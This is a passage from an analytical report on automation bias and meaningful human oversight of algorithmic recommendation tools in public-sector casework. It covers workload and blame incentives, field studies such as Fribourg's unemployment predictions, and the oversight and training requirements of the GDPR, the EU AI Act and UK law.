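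| Confidence signals | Staff spend their time on doubtful recommendations | Reasoning scores 7.6 points higher (interval 1.4 to 13.9) when combined with a statement of accuracy | Written medical cases with 72 AI-trained physicians | Staff trust wrong recommendations that have no warning |
| Explanations | Staff can check the tool's grounds against the file | No significant effect on police officers' trust; written reasoning increased over-reliance in a tutoring task | Police scenarios and online tutoring questions | A plausible explanation makes a wrong recommendation convincing |
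| Written reasons for both decisions | Agreeing is no longer the easier choice | No direct test; Polish and Swedish experience with one-sided rules differs | Employment services | Staff paste in standard phrases |
| Monitoring | Staff save time by intervening only when the tool is wrong | Changes slightly reduced accuracy, and people intervened less on the worst recommendations | Online prediction task, mostly with students | Monitors lack the information to recognise errors |

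## Workload, supervision and accountability

A trained caseworker can open the tenancy agreement, see that the tool is wrong and still accept its recommendation. The ethics article *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* calls this strong automation bias. Practice in finding a tool's errors mainly addresses weak automation bias, in which people never consult the evidence.

A caseworker may accept a recommendation she believes is wrong even if she does not trust the tool. Checking the recommendation takes time she needs for other cases, her supervisor can see that she overruled it, and an error is easier to defend if the tool made it too.

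### How many checks fit into a day

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a caseworker has a 480-minute day. A case takes 15 minutes if she accepts the recommendation, and 45 if she checks it properly and writes reasons. Each full check therefore costs 30 extra minutes. If she has to finish N cases a day, she has time for

full checks = (480 − 15N) / 30

| Cases per day | Minutes needed to accept them all | Minutes left | Full checks possible | Share of cases checked |
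|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 300 | 180 | 6 | 30% |
| 26 | 390 | 90 | 3 | 12% |
| 32 | 480 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

A caseworker with a quota of 32 cases can't check any of them fully, whatever training she has had. Below 32, she can fully check one fewer case for every two that a manager adds to her quota.

If a caseworker can check only six of the 20 files in her quota and picks them at random, she will catch at most 30 per cent of the tool's errors on average, even if she never misses an error in a file she checks. Training can raise this limit by helping her choose which files to check. A tool that is wrong in 10 per cent of cases makes two errors in 20 files on average, so six well-chosen checks could catch most of them.

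Faster checks help too. If the agency put the relevant documents on one screen and cut the full check to 30 minutes, she could do 12 checks with 20 cases and 6 with 26, but still none with 32.

Real caseworkers would cope in less orderly ways, such as skimming every file, working late or writing thinner reasons. Some errors also take only a minute to spot. An agency should therefore time its own staff before it sets a quota. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research suggesting that time pressure and complex tasks can increase over-reliance on decision support. Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* argues that productivity targets and hierarchy can make it rational to rely on the tool, and that people's ability to detect errors declines over time in such conditions. If so, a high quota could gradually undo what staff learned in training.

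### Why a shared error is easier to defend

If a caseworker accepts a wrong recommendation, she can point to the tool. If she overrules a right one, the mistake is hers alone. Let s be what a shared error costs her in blame, and o what an error of her own costs. Let q again be the chance, as she sees it, that the recommendation is wrong. Leaving aside the time it takes, overruling is the safer choice for her only when

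qs > (1 − q)o

which is the same as

q > o / (o + s)

If wrongly overruling a recommendation and wrongly accepting one are equally bad for a caseworker, she overrules whenever she thinks the recommendation is more likely wrong than right. If wrongly overruling is three times as bad for her, she has to be 75 per cent sure that the recommendation is wrong before she overrules it. If she is only 70 per cent sure, she will accept a recommendation that she believes is wrong. Training can make her surer when the evidence is good, but it doesn't change how bad each error is for her.

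Some evidence suggests that people do assign blame in this way. *The algorithm let them do it the algorithm helped them do it* describes experiments using scenarios from courts, hiring, university admissions and healthcare in which the outcome suggested a biased decision. Participants held the human decision-maker less responsible when an AI system had contributed. Advice from a human had about the same effect, so the protection seems to come from having any adviser. But *Computer Says No* (2021), a paper on algorithms and organisational responsibility, cites a laboratory study by Feier, Gogoll and Uhl in which people could shift blame more easily after delegating a task to a machine than to another person. Neither study measured how supervisors in a public agency judge their staff.

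*Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) describes related evidence from real decisions. In a 2023 study of bail hearings, Albright concluded that following a recommendation protected judges from blame if the defendant reoffended. The paper also cites a model by McLaughlin and Spiess in which the risk of an audit or a liability claim deters decision-makers from going against a recommendation.

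### Making people answer for their decisions

Accountability can also make people check more carefully. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that students working with an automated aid showed less automation bias when they were held accountable for either their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. *Computer Says No*, which cites the experiment, explains that people who feel accountable examine a decision more thoroughly and consider more information. The result gives an agency no reason to expect the same benefit from holding staff accountable for speed.

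In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students did a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among students the researchers had made accountable.

Results from professionals are less encouraging. When Mosier and colleagues imposed accountability on airline pilots in a simulator, it had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance did check the automation more and make fewer errors. However, the researchers made this comparison only afterwards, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. Pilots already answer for their work every day, so the experimenters' demand may have added little, and the same could be true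 of caseworkers.

Telling people they are responsible may not be enough either. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* reports that emphasising to users of a hiring tool that the final decision was theirs didn't help, but showing them ratings on several factors instead of a single overall score did. An on-screen message telling a caseworker she is responsible gives her no more time or information, and she may not expect anyone to ask how she decided.

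*Computer Says No* suggests that direct contact with the people affected might lead staff to examine recommendations more closely. Polish clerks sat opposite the jobseekers they profiled and still changed very few profiles, so contact alone is not enough.

### How predictions redirected caseworkers' effort in Fribourg

Caseworkers can also respond to a tool in ways that an overrule rate doesn't measure. Arni and Körtner studied a tool in the Swiss canton of Fribourg that predicted how long each new jobseeker would stay unemployed but didn't recommend any action. The employment service wanted caseworkers to identify people at risk of long-term unemployment early and give them more support.

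After the first meeting, the caseworker answered questions about the jobseeker's motivation, self-confidence and job search, and recorded her own estimate of how long he would be unemployed. The software combined her answers with administrative data and, for a randomly chosen half of her cases, showed her its prediction on a coloured "barometer". The analysis covers 3,183 jobseekers and 86 caseworkers from October 2013 to February 2014.

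Caseworkers gave more attention to the people who seemed to need it least. The table combines estimates from the study to show how seeing the prediction changed two outcomes.

| Predicted unemployment | Second meeting within 30 days | Found a job within three months |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 90 days | +5.9 points | +6.6 points |
| 91 to 180 days | −1.1 points | −0.8 points |
| More than 180 days | −1.5 points | −0.7 points |

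The effects for people with short predictions differ significantly from those for the middle group. The small declines in the other two rows could easily be due to chance. Caseworkers hardly changed how often they imposed sanctions, assigned people to programmes or required job applications. People with short predictions found work sooner with no clear loss in later earnings, but the twelve-month estimates are too imprecise to show a lasting gain.

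Caseworkers held more early meetings with people expected to find work quickly only when they saw the tool's forecast. Without it, they held no more early meetings with people they themselves expected to find work quickly than with others. This is evidence against the familiar explanation of cream-skimming, in which staff concentrate on easy cases because these produce good results.

Arni and Körtner explain it through the caseworker's reputation with her supervisor. Swiss employment offices are judged by an index that gives half its weight to the number of daily benefits paid, and most supervisors check it at least monthly. Only 23 per cent of caseworkers have written targets linked to the index, but supervisors discuss the results informally with another 57 per cent. Without a prediction, a caseworker can attribute a long spell of unemployment to a difficult case. If the tool predicted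 80 days and the jobseeker is still unemployed after 150, that excuse is weaker.

In their model, the supervisor expects the case to end within κp days, where p is the prediction and κ sets how strict the supervisor is. Let b be the number of days the caseworker expects without extra effort, after seeing the prediction. Effort e, between 0 and 1, is the share by which she can shorten this. To meet the supervisor's expectation she needs

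e = 1 − κp / b

whenever κp is less than b. Suppose that κ is 1 and she expects 100 days. A prediction of 120 days requires no extra effort, while a prediction of 80 days requires her to shorten the spell by a fifth. If she expects 300 days and the tool predicts 80, she would have to shorten it by almost three-quarters. She may then conclude that she can't avoid the blame and make no extra effort.

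The model therefore implies that effort should rise most when the tool and the caseworker both expect a short spell of unemployment. In those cases, seeing the prediction raised the chance of an early second meeting by about 13 percentage points. This fits the reputation explanation but doesn't prove it, because the experiment didn't vary whether supervisors could see the predictions. Arni and Körtner also had no data on which jobseekers the caseworkers thought would benefit most from a meeting. A second trial could hide the predictions from a random half of supervisors. If caseworkers under those supervisors still favoured jobseekers with short predictions, reputation would be a poor explanation.

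Caseworkers responded this way even though the tool's predictions explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in how long people were unemployed, compared with 3.3 per cent for their own estimates. Most had also refused to fill in the project's questionnaire until supervisors made it almost compulsory, and participation settled at about 90 per cent after a training session in September 2013. Instructions and training got staff to take part, but didn't direct their extra effort to the people the service wanted to help.

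### Approval rules and performance targets

An agency can make overruling harder or easier without changing the overrule right. The most direct way to make it harder is to require a supervisor's approval. Like requiring written reasons only for overrules, this makes disagreeing more work than agreeing. If a right decision is worth ten minutes of effort to the caseworker, as in the earlier example about written reasons, and approval takes five minutes, she has to be 75 per cent sure she is right before she overrules. If approval takes ten minutes, she will never overrule.

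A supervisor who signs a caseworker's decision to overrule the tool also takes on part of the blame, which lowers o in the blame formula. If a mistaken overrule used to bring the caseworker three times as much blame as an error made by following the tool, and now brings the same amount, the certainty she needs to protect herself falls from 75 to 50 per cent. Approval could therefore encourage overruling if it is quick, but would discourage it if it is slow or grudging. Allegheny County's call workers needed approval to close flagged reports and still closed about a third of them, but nobody compared them with staff who didn't need approval.

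An agency that wants a second person to review serious decisions can require approval for every decision of a given type. If every refusal of a housing supplement needs a signature, the caseworker faces the same delay whether or not the tool recommended the refusal. Later reviews should also cover both accepted and overruled recommendations, because staff learn that agreeing is safe if a supervisor questions only overrules. She can draw files at random from both groups and ask how the caseworker checked them, so that accepting without looking also carries a risk. She should judge each decision by what the caseworker could have known at the time.

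The effect of performance targets is harder to see. EIN, a British information service on immigration law, reports on software that rated visa applications red, amber or green. Inspectors were confident that staff did not automatically refuse red applications, and found that staff were comfortable recommending a visa once they had assessed the evidence. The inspectors were less reassured by the combination of "daily expectation" levels and grant rates of nearly 100 per cent. Such a rate may mean that the software sorted applications well, or that staff had no time to find a reason to refuse. The Home Office suspended the tool in 2020, but EIN reports that this followed legal action by two campaign groups, who said the tool discriminated by nationality.

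Casework quality can also suffer when no tool is involved. In British immigration decision-making units that missed their quality targets for more than two years, the causes cited included a management focus on productivity, shortened training and limited quality checks, according to EIN. An agency that introduces a tool into such an office shouldn't assume the software is the cause whenever a caseworker fails to check a recommendation.

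One remedy is to set the daily target in points that reflect how long each file takes. In the time-budget example, a full check takes three times as long as accepting a recommendation, so it could earn three points and an acceptance one. A day with 6 full checks and 14 acceptances would then earn 32 points, the same as 32 acceptances. Staff might claim points for checks they hadn't made, so the agency would have to compare a sample of the claims with the logs. It would also need 60 per cent more caseworkers to get through the same number of files at 20 a day instead of 32. A target for the number of overrules would be cheaper, but staff could meet it by rejecting good recommendations.

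### Whether agencies should have to prove that oversight works

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that such policies rely on abilities that people mostly lack. He examined 41 policies from around the world, including laws, proposals and guidance documents. These policies depend on people being able to recognise when an algorithm's output is wrong and depart from it for good reasons. According to Green, the great majority of the research contradicts this assumption. People, including experts, follow inaccurate advice and reject accurate advice. He cites London police officers who judged face-recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were, and American judges who often overruled recommendations to release defendants, which increased detention.

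The second part of his argument is that if everyone wrongly assumes that oversight works, a poor tool looks safe enough to adopt. When it causes harm, the frontline worker who had the final say is blamed, although agency leaders chose the tool and set up the process. The time budget shows how this could happen. A manager who demands 32 decisions a day makes checking impossible, but the caseworker's name is still on every decision.

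Green proposes that an agency first justify in writing why an algorithm is appropriate, with evidence that the planned oversight works and that the algorithm improves human decisions. The agency would then have to publish this justification and obtain public approval before using the algorithm. Without sufficient evidence, it shouldn't bring the algorithm into human decisions at all. Green doesn't conclude that agencies should never use algorithms or should let them decide alone. He argues that if an algorithm needs many corrections, the agency should improve it or stop using it rather than simply have staff overrule it more often.

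Green's case is weaker on training. He relies on Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion about training and instructions, but a bias can shrink without disappearing, as it did among Skitka's students after a brief explanation. Much of the other research he cites also tested people who had never practised with the tool's mistakes.

The main evidence against Green's argument comes from field studies. Green acknowledges that staff in Allegheny County corrected many of their tool's errors, but he also cites a study in which algorithmic errors made experts' judgements worse. The later Colorado trial suggests that child protection teams made good use of a score while departing from it freely. In the Swedish employment service, however, caseworkers' overrules lost most of the tool's small advantage, which supports Green. The field studies therefore show that overruling is sometimes useful, but they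 give an agency no reason to assume it will be.

Part of the dispute comes from using different comparisons. Suppose that staff alone decide 80 per cent of cases correctly, the tool alone 90 per cent, and staff with the tool 86 per cent. Staff are six percentage points more accurate with the tool than without it, as its supporters would expect, but four points less accurate than the tool alone, as Green would expect. The arrangement benefits an agency whose caseworkers would otherwise decide alone, but not one that introduced caseworkers as a safeguard against the tool's errors.

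A trial with trained staff, the real quota and the ordinary approval rules would separate these questions. It should report both the correct-overrule rate and the wrong-overrule rate. If staff with enough time and practice still rejected at least as many good recommendations as bad ones, that would support Green. If they removed more errors than they added, the reply would be right for that office. Oversight might also work at 20 cases a day but fail at 32, which would be evidence for using the tool only if the agency also paid for enough staff.

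An agency can produce such evidence before adopting the tool by testing its caseworkers on closed files. For a predictive tool, it could run a randomised trial like Colorado's that it is prepared to end. Requiring proof also delays good tools, which leaves claimants with worse decisions in the meantime.

A test on closed files will probably overstate how well oversight works, because no claimant is waiting and nobody will blame the caseworker if she is wrong. The agency should repeat the measurement once staff use the tool for real decisions.

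## What the law asks of overseers and their training

An agency in the European Union is already taking a legal risk if it gives caseworkers an overrule button but no guidance. From December 2027, doing so will very probably be illegal if the tool counts as high-risk. The two most important statutes are the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the AI Act. The GDPR restricts decisions that a computer makes alone, so it matters whether the caseworker really decides. The AI Act regulates the tool and the people who oversee it, and expressly requires training.

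### When a caseworker's decision counts as automated

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. A public agency can usually make such a decision only under a law that permits it and contains suitable safeguards.

Article 22 can apply to a recommendation tool even when a human takes the decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on SCHUFA, a German company whose credit scores help banks decide on loans. According to a Dutch government letter published by the senate, the Eerste Kamer (2025), the court held that a decision on a person's application is automated if it mainly depends on an automatically generated score, even if a human takes the final step. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the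 AI Act*, add that this holds even when the human has both the formal and the substantive power to decide otherwise.

An overrule right therefore doesn't settle whether a human makes the decision. In the fictional job centre, the clerk has the power to change the woman's category. But if he and his colleagues accept nearly every category without looking at anything else, a court could still conclude that the software decides.

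The Court set no rate of agreement with the recommendation above which a decision becomes automated, and the Dane County bail trial showed that a high rate would be ambiguous. An agency can get better evidence by having staff judge a random sample of cases before they see the recommendation, then comparing those decisions with the ones they make in ordinary cases.

In the SCHUFA case, one company produced the score and another used it, but a public agency often runs its own tool. The Dutch data protection authority still applies the Court's reasoning to public agencies. In its advice on the tax administration's selection tools, it concluded that agencies may select risky cases automatically without a specific law, as long as meaningful human intervention follows (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2024). They must also investigate and prevent discrimination beforehand.

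This matters for software that only marks files for a second look. According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025), a letter to the tax administration, some extra effort or a light check doesn't normally affect a person significantly. That changes if the agency stores the flag, shares it with other authorities, or checks the same people year after year. The letter's example is chronically ill people with low incomes and high medical deductions, whom a selection rule could keep picking out.

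If a decision counts as automated, the agency needs a law that allows it. Dutch law has a general provision for automated decisions by public bodies, but the authority considers the provision to lack the safeguards Article 22 requires. The agency must therefore check for each process whether other laws supply them. The rules are stricter for sensitive data such as health information. This could affect the job-centre tool, which counts illness as an obstacle to work.

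### What regulators count as meaningful intervention

European guidelines on Article 22 state that an organisation can't avoid the rule by fabricating human involvement and that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from March, turns this standard into practical questions. The authority published the final guidance on 23 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025).

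One example in the draft comes close to giving an overseer the power to overrule a system without instruction in how to use it. A manager receives an automatic alert that an employee is underperforming and sees at once that the system has linked it to the wrong person. But nobody has ever shown the manager how to make changes in the system, so the wrong result may stand even though he has noticed the error and has the evidence.

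The draft recommends training that covers how the tool reaches its results, which inputs matter most, how often it is wrong and how to recognise a probable error. Staff should know how to reject a result and feel confident that doing so won't harm them. The organisation may also give them guidelines for when a correction is necessary. The training should cover automation bias and algorithm aversion, and trainers shouldn't present the tool as infallible or better than people.

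Training can also discourage overruling. In a pilot study cited in the draft, a Polish job-centre adviser recalled that a trainer who had helped to design the profiling tool warned staff not to correct profiles, because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. An agency that records only attendance would still count this session as training.

The draft suggests several ways to test whether intervention is meaningful:

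- count how often staff reject the tool's result, as a starting point for further investigation;
- plant misleading data or wrong outputs and see whether staff detect them;
- have staff decide some cases before the tool does, and compare the results;
- add randomly chosen people to those the tool has selected, so that staff can't assume every file contains a problem;
- track complaints, objections and requests for human intervention.

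The draft also warns that monitoring can make staff less willing to question the tool openly.

The draft is guidance, and Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025) records that several respondents to the consultation asked what legal status it would have. But the authority has already used the same ideas in its supervision. In August 2025 it asked the tax administration for a plan to review more than 100 selection tools. The administration had reported human intervention for over three-quarters of them, and the authority told it to assess whether that intervention was meaningful.

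In the letter, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens sets out three conditions. Staff must have all the data relevant to the decision and be able to take individual circumstances into account. They must be competent to decide, which requires information and training, and must understand at least in outline how the tool works. They must also be able to overrule the tool, and must do so when necessary. If time pressure or a confusing system prevents this, the decision may still count as solely automated.

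A caseworker with an overrule button but no training fails the second condition as the authority describes it. A trained caseworker with the 32-case quota from the earlier time-budget example might fail the third. Article 22 doesn't mention training, so the legal argument for training is indirect. Untrained staff are less likely to exercise real judgement, and the agency will find it harder to show that they do. An untrained caseworker who reads the whole file and decides for herself could still be taking a human decision.

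### The Austrian employment service

An Austrian case about the employment service's tool for profiling jobseekers supports a duty to instruct staff. According to a footnote in the consultation draft by Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, an Austrian court ruled in 2023 that an organisation must train and instruct the people who assess the results, so that they don't adopt them uncritically. The footnote attributes the ruling to the Federal Administrative Court but gives a case identifier from Austria's Supreme Administrative Court.

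This is the closest a court comes to answering whether the ability to overrule a system is enough. A service that leaves the final decision to its advisers but never tells them how to treat the score would not meet this standard.

Instruction isn't necessarily sufficient, because under the SCHUFA judgment the outcome depends on how much weight the score has in the decision. Suppose an employment service tells every adviser to treat the score as a second opinion, but the advisers have five minutes per person and follow it almost every time. The instruction would show that the service intended the advisers to decide, but the time records would suggest that they didn't. A court that looks at the whole process, as the Court of Justice did, would have to consider both.

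An instruction meant to stop staff from accepting the tool's results uncritically should direct them to its likely errors. The Polish handbook instead directed them to doubts about the jobseeker.

### What the European Data Protection Supervisor recommends

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) gives practical advice and states that it does not interpret the law. It adopts the four conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues proposed, and assigns much of the work of meeting them to organisations and developers.

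Its minimum training content includes a sample of cases in which the tool was wrong and instruction on how to respond to at least the most common failures. This is close to error-exposure training, but it doesn't require staff to decide the cases themselves.

Overseers should also learn which kind of error does more harm. A bank might mainly want to avoid blocking honest customers, and a hospital to avoid missing a cancer. For decisions without a clear right answer, the EDPS recommends criteria that help staff judge whether a decision is good. A benefits office could likewise tell caseworkers how to weigh a wrongful refusal against an overpayment.

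When staff rely heavily on recommendations, the EDPS wants agencies to presume that the process is automated and so apply effective oversight. It also recommends regular external audits. One such audit found that Spanish police followed the VioGén tool's recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. The EDPS treats this as a reason to question how independent their judgement was, though the figure alone isn't enough to tell.

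Managers may also keep clerks from using their formal authority to overrule a system. The EDPS reports that some local managers in the Polish employment service discouraged or even prohibited changes to profiles because they feared scrutiny from above. An auditor who only read the national rules or looked at the screen would have missed this, because the rules and the software still allowed clerks to make changes.

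For important decisions, the EDPS suggests that a second person review the first decision, or that two people decide separately without seeing each other's answers. Separate decisions protect better against a shared mistake, unless both people start from the same recommendation.

### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act applies alongside the GDPR. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act's definition of an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations. A tool that only adds up points under rules written by people, as the Polish one did, may fall outside this definition, but the GDPR would still apply to it.

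The Act's duties on human oversight apply to high-risk systems, which include many tools used in public services, education and asylum. It divides these duties between the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, and the deployer, which uses it. A public authority can be either or both. A ministry that has a tool built and puts it into service under its own name is the provider, and it is also the deployer if its own staff use the tool.

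Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider must enable overseers to disregard the system's output and to stay aware that they may tend to rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training, and authority, as well as the necessary support".

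The overrule button meets part of Article 14, and permission to use it gives caseworkers the "authority" that Article 26 requires. Article 26 also requires training and support, which neither the button nor the permission provides. Experienced caseworkers may know how to assess a claim without knowing that the software doesn't read scanned letters, so their experience doesn't replace training on the tool. The Act doesn't set a number of training hours or require practice on the tool's errors.

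These duties don't yet apply. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The explanatory page *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives these delays as 16 and 12 months.

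The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also weakened Article 4, which covers AI literacy and isn't limited to high-risk systems. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure the AI literacy of their staff, but now they must take measures to support its development. The legislators thought a strict duty would not suit every organisation and would burden smaller firms in particular. The Commission and member states should help by offering training and information.

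Article 4 requires a public agency to do something about its staff's AI literacy, but not to show that they reached a particular level. A general course on AI could probably satisfy this requirement, even though the evidence that such courses help people catch errors is weak. The same course might not satisfy Article 26 once it applies, because that article concerns the competence needed to oversee a particular tool.

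Article 6(3) exempts some systems on the high-risk list from these duties if they don't pose a significant risk, which the provider assesses itself. One example is a system that checks a completed human assessment and isn't meant to replace or influence it without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that people can rely too much even on a tool meant only to support a decision, and that it is hard to prove the tool had no influence. The exemption matters less in casework than it might seem, because the Act doesn't allow it for systems that profile people, as tools that score individual claimants usually do.

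### A duty to raise awareness of a bias that is hard to prove

Laux and Ruschemeier believe Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They mainly criticize the Act for expressly giving only the provider the duty to enable awareness of automation bias, although the deployer controls many of its causes. The provider can change the screen and write better instructions, but it can't reduce a caseworker's quota or stop a supervisor from punishing her for overruling the system.

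One proposal is to read Articles 14 and 26 together, so that the "training" and "support" a deployer must provide include measures to make overseers aware of automation bias. Its proponents consider this interpretation plausible, but no court has to accept it, and the words "automation bias" don't appear in Article 26.

The meaning of "aware" is also unclear. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider cannot meet its duty just by adding a paragraph about automation bias to the manual, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so somebody has to check whether the measure worked. A law about awareness could also overlook useful measures such as a lighter workload, which they note reduces the bias without making anyone more aware of it.

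Even if a court accepted their interpretation, a claimant would struggle to prove a violation. Suppose the woman in the job-centre example complains that the clerk followed the software blindly. One wrong decision can't prove this, because he may have read the letter and misjudged it. Psychologists usually establish a bias from many decisions under controlled conditions, and repeating the conditions afterwards would be expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on experts, who could examine the information given to staff and the time stamps on their decisions. Records showing that a clerk accepted 60 categories without opening a document would be much stronger evidence than one mistake.

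Proving automation bias also requires a standard for the right decision. They discuss a hiring tool whose provider considers the results unfair if one group's selection rate is less than 80 per cent of another's. If the tool selects three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, which is unfair by the provider's standard. The employer's overseer may still judge the selection fair, and EU discrimination law doesn't bind her to the provider's threshold. If she accepts the result, it isn't clear that automation bias was the reason.

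This objection is weaker where the rules and documents give a clear answer, as in the housing-supplement example, where the adult son has moved out. Seeded cases would also avoid much of the problem of proof. Laux and Ruschemeier themselves suggest that such tests could become the gold standard, though they doubt that legislators will demand them for every high-risk system. Green's proposal goes further than the Act, as it would require agencies to prove in advance that oversight works.

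The Act's concern with automation bias could also encourage the opposite error. The Act names no other bias, so a provider may prefer a design that makes overseers too suspicious over one that makes them too trusting. Claimants would be harmed when caseworkers reject correct recommendations. Laux and Ruschemeier recommend that the technical standards for the Act refer to current research on how people work with AI, including other biases. A standard could then require agencies to measure how often caseworkers wrongly overrule the system, as well as how often they miss its errors.

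Complying with the AI Act doesn't guarantee compliance with the GDPR. Even if the provider has explained automation bias and the agency has trained its staff, the final decision may still depend mainly on the score. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that Article 22 of the GDPR could then apply. An agency can't use a training certificate to show that people made a particular group of decisions.

### The United Kingdom and Australia

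British courts have long held that when a statute gives a public body discretion, the body must not "fetter" that discretion by following a policy so rigidly that it won't consider an individual case. This rule doesn't depend on data protection law. In *British Oxygen* (1971), the House of Lords accepted that an authority may have a policy, as long as it remains willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

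The same reasoning should apply to a recommendation tool. If the statute gives caseworkers discretion, a manager who forbids them to depart from the tool's score would probably be acting unlawfully. An office whose staff treat the score as final and refuse to read a doctor's letter might also be acting unlawfully. Staff who don't know when they may depart from the tool are more likely to apply it rigidly, though a lack of training does not by itself break this rule. The rule helps less where a statute leaves no discretion.

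The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22. A decision is now solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved in taking it, and anyone assessing this must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. The Act doesn't list training as a condition. It permits more automated decisions than before, subject to safeguards such as the right to contest the decision and obtain human intervention, but keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data.

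A British agency whose caseworkers never use their power to overrule the system may therefore still decide lawfully, but only if it treats the decision as automated and provides those safeguards. If it tells claimants that a caseworker decides, it needs evidence that one does. This is consistent with the ICO's guidance that routine agreement with the system, without proof of an assessment, may amount to automation.

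Assessors using Australia's aged care assessment tool met the older person but could not overrule the tool's result, even if they thought it was wrong. A bill proposed to give them that power, which would remove an obstacle that no training can overcome. But if Australia added only the power, its assessors would be in the same position as the Polish clerks in 2014, and would still need time, guidance and protection from blame.

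### Checklist for an agency in the EU

The requirements in the first two columns are legally binding. The last column contains recommendations, but a regulator may use them to judge whether human intervention was meaningful under Article 22.

| Check | Required now | Required for high-risk AI from 2 December 2027 | Recommended by Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens or the EDPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who really decides? | If a decision with serious effects depends mainly on the score, a law must permit it and provide safeguards | Overseers can disregard the output | Staff can use relevant facts that the tool lacks |
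| Are staff trained? | The agency takes measures to support AI literacy | Overseers have the necessary competence and training | Training covers the tool's known failures and how to respond to them |
| Do they know about automation bias? | No specific duty | The provider enables overseers to stay aware of it | Training also covers algorithm aversion |
| Can they act on their judgement? | Their involvement must be more than a formality if the agency relies on it to avoid Article 22 | Overseers have the necessary authority and support | Staff have enough time and don't fear punishment for overruling |
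| Can the agency show that oversight works? | It can demonstrate compliance with the GDPR, usually including a data protection impact assessment | The system keeps records of its operation | The agency plants errors, has staff judge some cases first and commissions external audits |
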